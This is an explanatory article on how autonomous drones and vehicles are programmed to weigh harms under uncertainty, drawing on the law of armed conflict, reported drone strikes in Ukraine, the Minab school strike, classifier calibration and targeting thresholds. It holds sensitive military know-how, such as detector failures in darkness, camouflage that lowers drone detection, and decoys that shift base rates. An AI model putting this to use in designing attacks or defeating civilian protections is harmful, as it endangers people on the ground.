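# Programming drones and other autonomous systems to trade off harms under uncertainty

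## What is being decided, and who sets the terms

An autonomous system can reach a point where every available action may hurt someone, such as when an armed drone loses contact with its operator, a delivery drone's motor is failing, or a driverless car cannot stop in time. Its software then has seconds to choose an action based on poor information. Programming that choice draws on the law of armed conflict, statistics, engineering, and philosophical work about when one person may expose another to risk. Weapons are the hardest case because the people who launch them intend to destroy something, and the law allows this only under certain conditions.

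In an invented example, an armed drone is circling over the edge of an enemy-held town. Its camera picks up a truck beside a wall, and its image classifier, the software that sorts what the camera sees into types, gives an 80 per cent probability that the truck is military. A clinic stands sixty metres away. A taxi has just stopped behind the truck, and the picture is too coarse to show whether anyone is in it. The enemy is jamming the radio link, so the operator, who would normally look at the picture and decide, gets a frozen image for several seconds at a time and may soon get nothing.

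Whether the drone should attack involves several decisions, which a programmer has to separate. What is the vehicle? How confident is the classifier, and how confident must it be? If its stated confidence is accurate, one in five trucks like this one is not military. Who else is nearby? The taxi may hold three people or nobody, and patients may be walking up from the road. Would the likely harm to them be acceptable for the sake of hitting one truck? Should the drone act now or wait? Another circle might show the taxi leaving, but the link might fail first, or the truck might drive off.

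Most of the answers exist before the drone takes off. The split varies from weapon to weapon, but it runs roughly like this:

| Decision | Programmers, months ahead | Commanders, before launch | The drone, at the moment of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is this? | Choose the object types and the training images | Choose the area and the type of target | Matches the picture to a type |
| How sure are we? | Choose how the software calculates its confidence | Set the minimum confidence for an attack | Compares its score with the minimum |
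| Who else is nearby? | Decide whether the software looks for bystanders at all | Supply maps of protected sites such as the clinic | Detects the taxi, or misses it |
| Is the harm acceptable? | Choose how to express harm and military value | Set the limit for this kind of target | Applies the limit to its own estimate |
| Should we wait? | Write the routines for a lost link | Choose between attacking, circling and returning | Registers the lost link and runs the chosen routine |

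The drone's own column holds measurements and comparisons. The standards come from people, some of whom wrote them long before and knew nothing about this town. The row on waiting matters most in this example. If the commander chose "return" as the response to a lost link, the drone turns back when it is jammed, and nobody needs a number for the taxi. If the commander chose "attack", the software has to settle every other question without human input.

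Choosing where a weapon operates can decide as much as choosing its software. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers point out that a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects is not necessarily indiscriminate if it operates only underwater. Similarly, the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities in the Gulf War were far too inaccurate for that use, but they might have passed a legal review for use where no civilians live. Restricting the location does not solve the problem when the target is a truck beside a clinic.

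### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines it in nearly the same words and includes weapons that an operator supervises and could override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, says the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Government experts in Geneva adopted a report with a similar core description by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but their talks have yet to produce binding rules.

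There is still disagreement about which systems count as autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) attribute much of it to definitions serving different purposes, since one that suits a broad legal norm may be useless for writing a training manual. The definition above, which they call the "standard" view, covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on enemy radar, some of them decades old. Read literally, it even covers a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda.

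"Demanding" definitions require more of a system. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, and stated in the same document that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry, which has since softened the definition, chose it to support that statement. They also criticize a 2022 definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states and may also be able to change its own rules of operation. Lundgren and Wood argue that no state could adequately test such a weapon before use, so this wording would make every autonomous weapon illegal from the outset. That objection seems too strong, because any computer with a memory changes its internal states, and Taddeo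 and Blanchard make the rewriting of rules optional. It applies only to weapons that continue learning in the field.

The broad definition is more useful for asking who decides, because it is based on who picks the target. A landmine is cruder than a drone with a camera and a classifier, but in both cases someone set the conditions for an explosion in advance and then left.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, adds a human "out of the loop" and treats the difference between on and out as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. A commander can switch the gun off but has little control over any given shot. The US Navy's Phalanx defensive system and Israel's Iron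 Dome also permit human control, though no person can monitor and react as fast as the machines do.

These arrangements produce different results when the link fails, as in the clinic case. If the drone receives no response, it will not attack if the operator must approve the attack, but it will go ahead if the operator can only veto it. In the second case the drone no longer has a human on the loop, so a label that was accurate at launch may be wrong by the time of the strike.

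NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

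### Three legal duties and six steps

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Its central rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but two of those rules, distinction and proportionality, also bind states as customary law.

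Distinction (Article 48, with Article 51) is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Article 51 also forbids weapons and methods that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. The taxi is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military ends, and the clinic also has special protection. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are.

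Proportionality (Article 51, repeated in Article 57) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on the harm and advantage the attacker had reason to expect, so an attack can break the rule without killing anyone or comply with it despite killing several civilians. The treaty gives no figure for "excessive".

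Article 57 requires attackers to take practical precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, prefer the target less dangerous to civilians when two offer a similar advantage, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is difficult to meet for the drone over the clinic because it continues after launch, and once the link is lost, only the software can act on it.

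Armed forces spread these duties over a planning process, the targeting cycle. Kwik and colleagues describe six steps from US and NATO practice and place the legal tests among them:

1. In goal analysis, the commander works out what the higher command wants to achieve. No legal test applies yet, but the goal later determines how much a truck is worth.
2. In target analysis, staff identify possible targets, verify that they are military and make a first estimate of the danger to civilians around them.
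3. In capability analysis, they choose a weapon and a way of delivering it. Proportionality and the duty to minimise harm come in here, so this step carries the most legal work.
4. In capability assignment, the commander matches weapon to target, adds any safeguards and passes the order down.
5. In execution, the unit runs through a miniature version of the cycle with what it can now see, up to the point after which nobody can call the weapon back.
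6. In assessment, the unit reports the effects on the target and on civilians, and the cycle begins again.

When a drone is remotely piloted, people carry out the fifth step while looking at the scene. In an autonomous drone, software carries out that step and may also take over part of the second, because a commander who sends the drone to look for "military trucks" in an area has verified only a type of object. Nobody has yet verified the particular truck it finds on a road next to a clinic.

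Kwik and colleagues sketch a system that would run all the legal tests itself. They present it as deliberately optimistic and do not claim that anyone could build each module. The sketch is useful because it shows which inputs the tests need, above all estimates of civilian harm and military advantage. It also shows that several steps use these two estimates, so an error in either one affects more than one step.

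### What fielded weapons do in late 2026

The most common form of autonomy on the Ukrainian front covers only the end of the flight. An operator finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone through the final seconds, holding its lock after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and the Hindustan Times reports that both Russia and Ukraine now use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry maintains that a human makes the decision to use the technology. Even if so, the person who chose the target can no longer call off the attack if a taxi pulls up after the link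 has gone.

In a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. According to a New York Times investigation cited by the Hindustan Times, software on one of them chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three of them.

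Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, calls the same strike a "less comprehensive" form of autonomy. Both descriptions are consistent with the facts, since people chose the petrol station and the type of object, and the software chose the specific object. A narrow classifier of this sort only identifies objects. Unless someone adds other software, it cannot assess who is standing near an object or whether harm to them would be acceptable.

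Ukraine has also used such weapons, according to its own officials and manufacturers. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. A drone maker gave New Scientist a similar account in June 2026, which Actualno's *Украински AI* relays in Bulgarian. He said that in a single trial, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and killed two soldiers. The two men may be describing the same attack, and nobody has published proof of it. Ukraine's rules bar fully autonomous targeting in the final stage.

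An older claim has a similar weakness. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. Many newspapers took this to be the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The panel described what the drones could do without a data link, but it did not establish that they were operating in that mode or that they had killed anyone. The report matters to the history of the debate, but the Zaporizhzhia wreckage is much better evidence.

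Even that evidence became available largely by luck. It comes from one side in the war, and it exists because the onboard computer module was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the navigation images and the code listing what to attack. A drone that holds a target chosen by a human and a drone that picks its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer, so observers may be unable to tell them apart by looking. The Turkish outlet Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks. For most strikes, then, outsiders have to rely on the word of the army that carried them out. Counts of "AI-guided" hits do not help, because they include both kinds of weapon.

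### Civilian drones and cars

A delivery drone that loses a motor over a busy street has to come down somewhere, and a driverless car may be able to avoid a pedestrian only by swerving towards a cyclist. *Warfare* observes that these machines use computer vision much like that of the weapons, though the training data may differ. They too act on standards their makers set in advance. But nobody involved wants anyone hurt. The software has no target to verify and no military advantage to weigh against the harm, so the remaining question is how to divide an unwanted risk among the people within reach. Engineers and ethicists have worked out methods for this question in more detail for traffic than for war, because in traffic it arises on its own.

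## Identifying people and objects from uncertain data

The drone above the town has a camera that produces a grid of brightness values, which the classifier turns into "military truck, 80 per cent". The estimate of harm and the decision to attack or wait both depend on that number. The way the software calculates the number doesn't make it a probability, even though it looks like one.

### From pixels to a confidence score

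The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. During training, software adjusts the settings of the chain until it gives the right labels for a large set of example pictures. For a new picture, the last step produces one raw score, a logit, for each label on the network's list. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the software converts them with the softmax function, which Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, sets out as

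$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit for label $c$ and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the list has three labels, and the truck beside the wall gets logits of 3.0 for "military truck", 1.4 for "civilian truck" and 0 for "bus". Raising $e$ to these powers gives 20.1, 4.1 and 1. Dividing each by the total gives 80, 16 and 4 per cent.

These figures add up to 100 per cent, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't make them match how often the network is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) shows an image classifier whose scores are too close to zero and one. The figures also cover only the labels on the list. If the picture shows a combine harvester, they still add up to 100 per cent, and the network labels the harvester a truck or a bus.

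Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a calibrated detector as one whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Testers check this by running the classifier on pictures with known answers, grouping the results by score and counting the correct ones in each group. If only 60 in 100 of the pictures scored near 80 per cent are classified correctly, the classifier is overconfident. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number before the softmax step. Dividing by 2 turns the truck's 80, 16 and 4 per cent into 60, 27 and 13. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier makes the same number of mistakes, but its confidence scores are more realistic.

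Choosing the right divisor takes labelled pictures, ideally from the place where the classifier will work. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that such labels are often missing. In an enemy-held town, for example, nobody can inspect the trucks to confirm what they are, so engineers have to calibrate on pictures from somewhere else. In experiments on three image collections, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) found much larger calibration errors on new kinds of picture than on the kind used for calibration. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test in fog where recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

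### Rare targets and false alerts

How often an alert is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system observes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass below the drone and 20 of them are military. The detector catches 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 980. That produces 19 true alerts and about 29 false ones, so about 39 per cent of its alerts are correct. The detector still classifies about 970 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 97 per cent accuracy.

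The general formula is Bayes' rule. With base rate $b$, detection rate $s$ and false-alert rate $f$,

$$P(\text{military}\mid\text{alert}) = \frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f} = \frac{0.02\times0.95}{0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.03}\approx 0.39$$

On a supply road where half the vehicles are military, 97 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A confidence score calibrated on a test set in which half the examples are tanks will therefore be far too high over a town where tanks are rare.

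A second alert can make an identification much more reliable. If another sensor has the same error rates but its errors are independent, it flags about 18 of the 19 military vehicles again and only about one of the 29 others. A double alert is then right about 95 per cent of the time. But if the second check repeats the first one's errors, for instance because the same software analyses the same misleading tarpaulin from the same side, all 48 vehicles are flagged again and the figure stays at 39 per cent. Real second checks usually fall between these cases.

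An average false-alert rate can also hide one very bad type of mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and a hundred school buses, it would attack about ten of each. Trumbull suggests that the commander could reduce the risk without changing the classifier, by sending the drone at night, when the buses are probably empty, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools, where the buses park. The exclusion zone would reduce the number of buses in the camera's view, so a larger share of the vehicles in view would be armoured. Flying at night would not reduce the number of false alerts, but each one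 would be less likely to kill children.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Researchers have long described image recognition as brittle outside the conditions it was trained on. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons published up to 2023, reports this problem. Experiments from 2026 measure how large the effect can be.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. On MSTAR, the standard collection of SAR images of ten military vehicle types, modern networks identify the vehicle type correctly about 99 per cent of the time. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining strip of ground. The network still identified the vehicle type correctly 73 per cent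 of the time from the ground alone, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

He then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scenery. He trained the network on images from sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a factory site, a built-up area and woodland. Random guessing would be right about 2.5 per cent of the time.

| What the network saw | Correct, familiar scenes | Correct, new scenes |
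|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The network did better in the new scenes with the background removed, so the background had been causing errors. A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better and scored 16.8 per cent on whole images.

Accuracy also depended on the angle at which the radar looked down. It averaged 57 per cent when that angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest one in training, and 26 per cent at 45 degrees away. In a further test, the network had seen 30 vehicle types at the test angle and another ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten correctly just 9 per cent of the time and assigned almost 90 per cent of their images to one of the 30 familiar types. A gap in the reference library therefore produces a wrong name instead of an "unknown" that would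 alert someone. Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with that of the nearest reference image and passing the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This is easy and sensible, but a drone can't consult an analyst when its communications are jammed.

This single-author preprint used one main network. Telling 40 types apart is also harder than telling military from civilian, and confusing two makes of lorry counts as an error even though it might make no difference to a strike. The 22.8 per cent score therefore does not predict how often a weapon would choose correctly. The more useful finding is that a score near 97 per cent in familiar settings did not predict the sharp drop elsewhere.

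For people on the ground, the main risk is that the software misses them. In the preprint *AegisBench*, two high-school authors, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), tested three detectors of different designs on two collections of drone photographs made for search and rescue. They altered the pictures to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain, glare and low light, each at three strengths. They set each detector's confidence threshold beforehand on clear pictures, as a crew would have to before a mission. On clear pictures, the detectors found between 75 and 89 per cent of the people. On pictures darkened to about 1/22 of normal brightness, roughly a dim dusk, all three found nobody in either collection.

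As a check, one detector was run on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of 759 people. There were no daytime pictures of the same streets, so part of that failure may come from the unfamiliar urban setting. Extra training on darkened pictures raised detection in the darkest artificial condition to between 6 and 19 per cent, but the detector still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs. On one collection of pictures, the worst glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655.

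If the detector misses a bystander, the software leaves that person out of its estimate of harm, because a street full of people it cannot see produces the same output as an empty street. This also complicates Trumbull's advice to fly at night, when school buses are empty, since darkness may hide people walking along the road. A thermal camera would help, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend one for night searches. They add that an aircraft can easily measure the light around it, so software could at least detect when it is too dark to rely on an ordinary camera.

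### Camouflage and decoys

In war, the opponent also deliberately makes objects harder to identify. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines naming the vehicle correctly with drawing an accurate box around it, fell from 86.6 to 56.8. The score was lowest, at 54.1, for vehicles camouflaged with branches and foliage.

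The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were usually still easy to see, but the detector lost the details that distinguish one turreted, tracked vehicle from another. Performance might be worse from the air, where each vehicle covers far fewer pixels, but the experiment did not test this. Adding training pictures on which an image generator had painted camouflage brought the score back up to 69.9. Laying black bars across the training pictures instead brought it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from practice with half-hidden vehicles.

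The generated pictures work best when developers know roughly what the camouflage will look like, but an opponent can look for patterns they have not foreseen. *VFACamou* (2026) describes computer-designed camouflage for people, meant to defeat drone vision, that lowered detection rates in tests on eight detectors.

A decoy causes the opposite error. A good dummy tank has the outline that the classifier was trained to find, so a working classifier gives it a high score. Another pass with the same camera will probably repeat the mistake. A sensor that measures something else, such as engine heat, may catch it, unless the enemy has put a heater inside. Decoys also let the enemy change the base rate. If the enemy adds 40 dummies to the 1,000 vehicles and the detector flags them as often as it flags real targets, the share of correct alerts drops from 39 to 22 per cent. Hitting a dummy gains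 the attacker almost nothing, and the blast is just as dangerous to anyone nearby.

### Outdated intelligence

Some identification errors are already in the targeting data before any sensor is switched on. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles struck a girls' school in the city of Minab. Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* cited two unnamed sources who said old data may have been the cause. People, rather than an autonomous weapon, had put the site on the target list. Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead in all, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Satellite pictures showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound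 in 2013, and a fence between them by 2016.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a separate system and the main targeting database continued to list the school as a Guard facility. Some staff apparently expected Maven, Palantir's AI targeting platform, to catch out-of-date records. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and disputes that its software caused the strike. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the targeting platform carried warnings to check old records, but commanders in a hurry set them aside. These accounts rest largely on anonymous officials, and by July the Pentagon had not published its findings.

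A more accurate image classifier does not protect against outdated records if it only matches buildings to those records. Suppose the match is 99 per cent certain, but only 70 per cent of records this old are still correct. The chance that the building is the military site in the record is then about 69 per cent, but the display still shows 99 per cent. A programmer can attach a date to each record and lower the confidence as the record ages. People at Minab reportedly overrode the warnings they had, so a stricter design would block any attack based on an old record until someone had checked it.

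### Ensembles and conformal prediction

Software can also output explicit uncertainty estimates, but this work is unfinished for radar targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists both uncertainty estimation and the recognition of unfamiliar targets among future tasks.

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately, from different starting points or on different pictures. The average of their scores is the confidence, and the spread indicates doubt. Five models that all give 68 per cent for "military truck" have the same average as five that give 95, 90, 85, 40 and 30, but the spread in the second group is a reason for the operator to look again. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) applies the idea to simulated aerial pictures of a city, with six training conditions and 15 test sets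 of increasingly mixed weather. Its matching step keeps the models' conflicting labels.

Agreement among models is reassuring only if they fail in different ways, just as a second look helps only if it doesn't repeat the first error. The three detectors in the low-light test had quite different designs, but all three found nobody, so an ensemble of them would have been unanimous and wrong.

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Pourkamali-Anaraki describes the procedure, which for a 90 per cent guarantee runs as follows:

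1. Set aside some labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on, say 99.
2. For each picture, subtract the softmax score of the correct label from 1. A large result means that the classifier found the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 results from small to large and take the 90th. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new picture, keep every label whose softmax score is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.85, the set includes every label that scores 15 per cent or more. The truck near the clinic scored 80, 16 and 4 per cent, so its set contains both "military truck" and "civilian truck", which is a much more useful warning than the 80 per cent score alone. Pourkamali-Anaraki tried the method on aerial pictures of events such as floods and traffic collisions, and found it useful even with few labelled examples.

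The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new picture could have come from the same shuffled pile as the 99. Its result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of landing in the first 90, even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. The argument no longer holds if new pictures come from a different pile. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar medical images but failed when only the mix of classes changed. On a battlefield, the mix, the scenery and the light all change, and an opponent deliberately looks for cases unlike those in the pile.

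One correction, described in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026), recovered some of the lost reliability in tests on small standard image collections, but it produced larger prediction sets. The proofs assume a limit on how much the images have changed, and nobody can guarantee that an enemy will stay within that limit.

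Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a system can reach 90 per cent by covering every familiar case and failing systematically on the unfamiliar ones. In the example of 1,000 vehicles, single labels that are right for 970 of them satisfy a 95 per cent guarantee, although most of the "military" labels are wrong. Engineers can limit the share of civilian vehicles whose set leaves out "civilian" by calibrating each class separately, as *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes. With a limit of 1 per cent, up to about ten of the 980 civilian vehicles could still get a set that says only "military", alongside at most 20 real targets.

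### Why civilian status is harder than object type

A truck can be identified as a truck regardless of who drives it, and someone can later inspect it to check. But that identification doesn't settle whether an attacker may lawfully target it. Tanks are military by their nature, but as the Lieber Institute article explains, other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian truck can be a lawful target while it carries shells to the front and protected the next day when it carries flour, though it may look identical in images from both days.

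A person's legal status can change in seconds. A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in the fighting. A soldier gains protection by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. Status therefore depends on conduct, injury and intent, but a camera records only their outward signs. A man with a rifle at a farm gate may be a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep. Someone lying in a ditch may be wounded, hiding or taking aim. Someone raising his arms may be surrendering or waving to a friend.

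A visible feature may prove little about what an object is. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an invented scenario in which a classifier cannot tell whether a fishing boat is military or civilian because the boat carries a harpoon. A heat map shows the operator which part of the image raised the military score, and the operator resolves the doubt. A drone that has lost its link to the operator would have only the ambiguous score.

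More training pictures would not fully solve this. Developers can establish what model a truck was, but often nobody can establish what a man in a photograph intended, so there is no correct label to train on or calibrate against. One of the search-and-rescue collections in the low-light test uses actors who play injured and lost people, but the detectors only have to find a person. A system whose only labels are "soldier" and "civilian" can correctly label a surrendering soldier as "soldier" with a score of 99 per cent, but that score does not reflect any uncertainty about whether the system may shoot him.

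## How certain a system must be before it uses force

Even if a drone's classifier is well calibrated, someone has to decide whether an 80 per cent probability that an object is a military truck is enough for an attack. A system's certainty threshold is the probability below which it may not attack. The law of war has a rule about doubt but doesn't specify a probability, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether one threshold could suit every target.

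### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must also presume that the enemy isn't using homes, schools, places of worship or other objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes for military action.

The rule on objects is narrower. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Lieber Institute, Articles of War, 2023) that it leaves out means of transport, which often serve both civilian and military purposes. On that reading, no presumption protects the truck beside the wall, although one does protect the people in the taxi. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) takes a broader view, under which doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects.

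The treaty does not state how much doubt triggers the presumption. Its drafters rejected a Belgian and British proposal to keep the presumption in place until there were reasonable grounds to think a person was about to commit a hostile act. If any doubt were enough, every attack would require complete certainty, and states have never fought that way. The United Kingdom applies the rule only to "substantial doubt" and adds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Under Norway's military manual, the doubt must be weighed against the consequences of not attacking. Under a 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold fire. There is wide agreement only that an attack based on speculation is unlawful.

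In July 2023 the United States changed its position on whether people should be presumed to be civilians. Since 2015, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual had denied that any such legal presumption existed, on the grounds that it might demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The revised manual tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, commanders acting in good faith may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they have taken feasible precautions. There is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and what is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians from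 a mistake, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Being a man of military age is not enough to make someone a target. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) still cites the 2023 wording as the department's guidance.

Some military lawyers disliked the change. Dunlap (2023) argues in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* that it could endanger both groups. A lawyer who used to advise commanders complains in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that legal advisers must now invoke the presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it. Nasu and Watts object that the new American rule is not limited to cases of doubt, so soldiers must start by treating everyone as a civilian.

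Software looks safer when it treats a potential target as civilian by default and allows an attack only if the evidence reaches a threshold. A programmer could instead make "target" the default and block the attack when something raises a doubt, but that design fails whenever the software is wrong without registering any doubt, as when Shaya's radar network classified unfamiliar vehicles as types it knew. The civilian default still fails if the software scores the evidence too highly, but a sensor that returns nothing useful cannot trigger an attack. Neither design would have helped much at Minab if the record was as outdated as reported, because anyone who trusted it had information indicating a military objective. Protection there depended on the separate duty to verify the target.

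### Schmitt and Schauss's alternative to a fixed threshold

Schmitt and Schauss, a law professor and a US Army lawyer, reject the idea of a single level of certainty. They propose that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, and they express this as

$$V_{DE}\cdot P_{DE} > V_{UH}\cdot P_{UH}$$

On the left, $V_{DE}$ is the value of the effect the attacker wants and $P_{DE}$ is the probability of achieving it. On the right, $V_{UH}$ is the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian or a civilian object, and $P_{UH}$ is the probability of that harm.

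They then calculate $P_{DE}$ as the product of three factors: the probability that the identification is correct, the probability that the strike kills or damages the target, and the strength of the link between that damage and the wanted effect. For example, an insurgent leader may be inside a building. Live video of him walking in supports the identification better than an informant's report from several days ago. Whether the strike would kill him depends on the weapon, the walls and the floor he is on. His death may achieve little if a capable deputy replaces him the next day, but it may be enough if the attacker needs only a few hours of confusion. $P_{UH}$ is the probability of misidentification multiplied by the probability that the strike does its damage.

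The value of the effect also changes with the situation. Destroying a command link is worth less when the enemy has a backup, and attacking troops who are fleeing in disarray usually achieves less than attacking troops who are fighting. Schmitt and Schauss therefore warn against applying the formula mechanically. They offer it to help commanders organise their thinking, and they name no threshold. A programmer has to choose one, because the drone must compare its score with something.

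### The decision-theoretic threshold

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a simple way to calculate a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is genuine, $B$ the gain from striking a genuine target and $L$ the loss from striking a civilian. The expected gain from attacking is $pB$ and the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If holding fire counts as zero, attacking is better only when

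$$pB > (1-p)L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

Schmitt and Schauss's inequality reduces to this one if the strike is equally likely to do its damage whether or not the identification is correct. $B$ is then the value of the effect, reduced if the damage is only weakly linked to that effect. If the two chances differ, the threshold changes. Suppose an attacker is unsure whether a building is a hardened bunker or a civilian store, and the bomb would certainly destroy a store but would destroy a bunker only half the time. If $L$ is nine times $B$, the attacker must be about 95 per cent sure that the building is a bunker, up from 90 per cent when the chances are equal.

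| Loss from striking a civilian, compared with the gain from striking a real target | Certainty threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

Being 80 per cent certain about the truck is enough only if the loss is less than four times the gain. In the 1,000-vehicle example, the detector's alerts were right 39 per cent of the time, so attacking on one alert would be justified only if the loss were less than two-thirds of the gain. Few people would consider the loss of a civilian vehicle and its occupants that small compared with the gain from destroying an army truck. $L$ covers only the harm from misidentifying the target. Harm to the clinic next to a genuine army truck is incidental and needs its own estimate.

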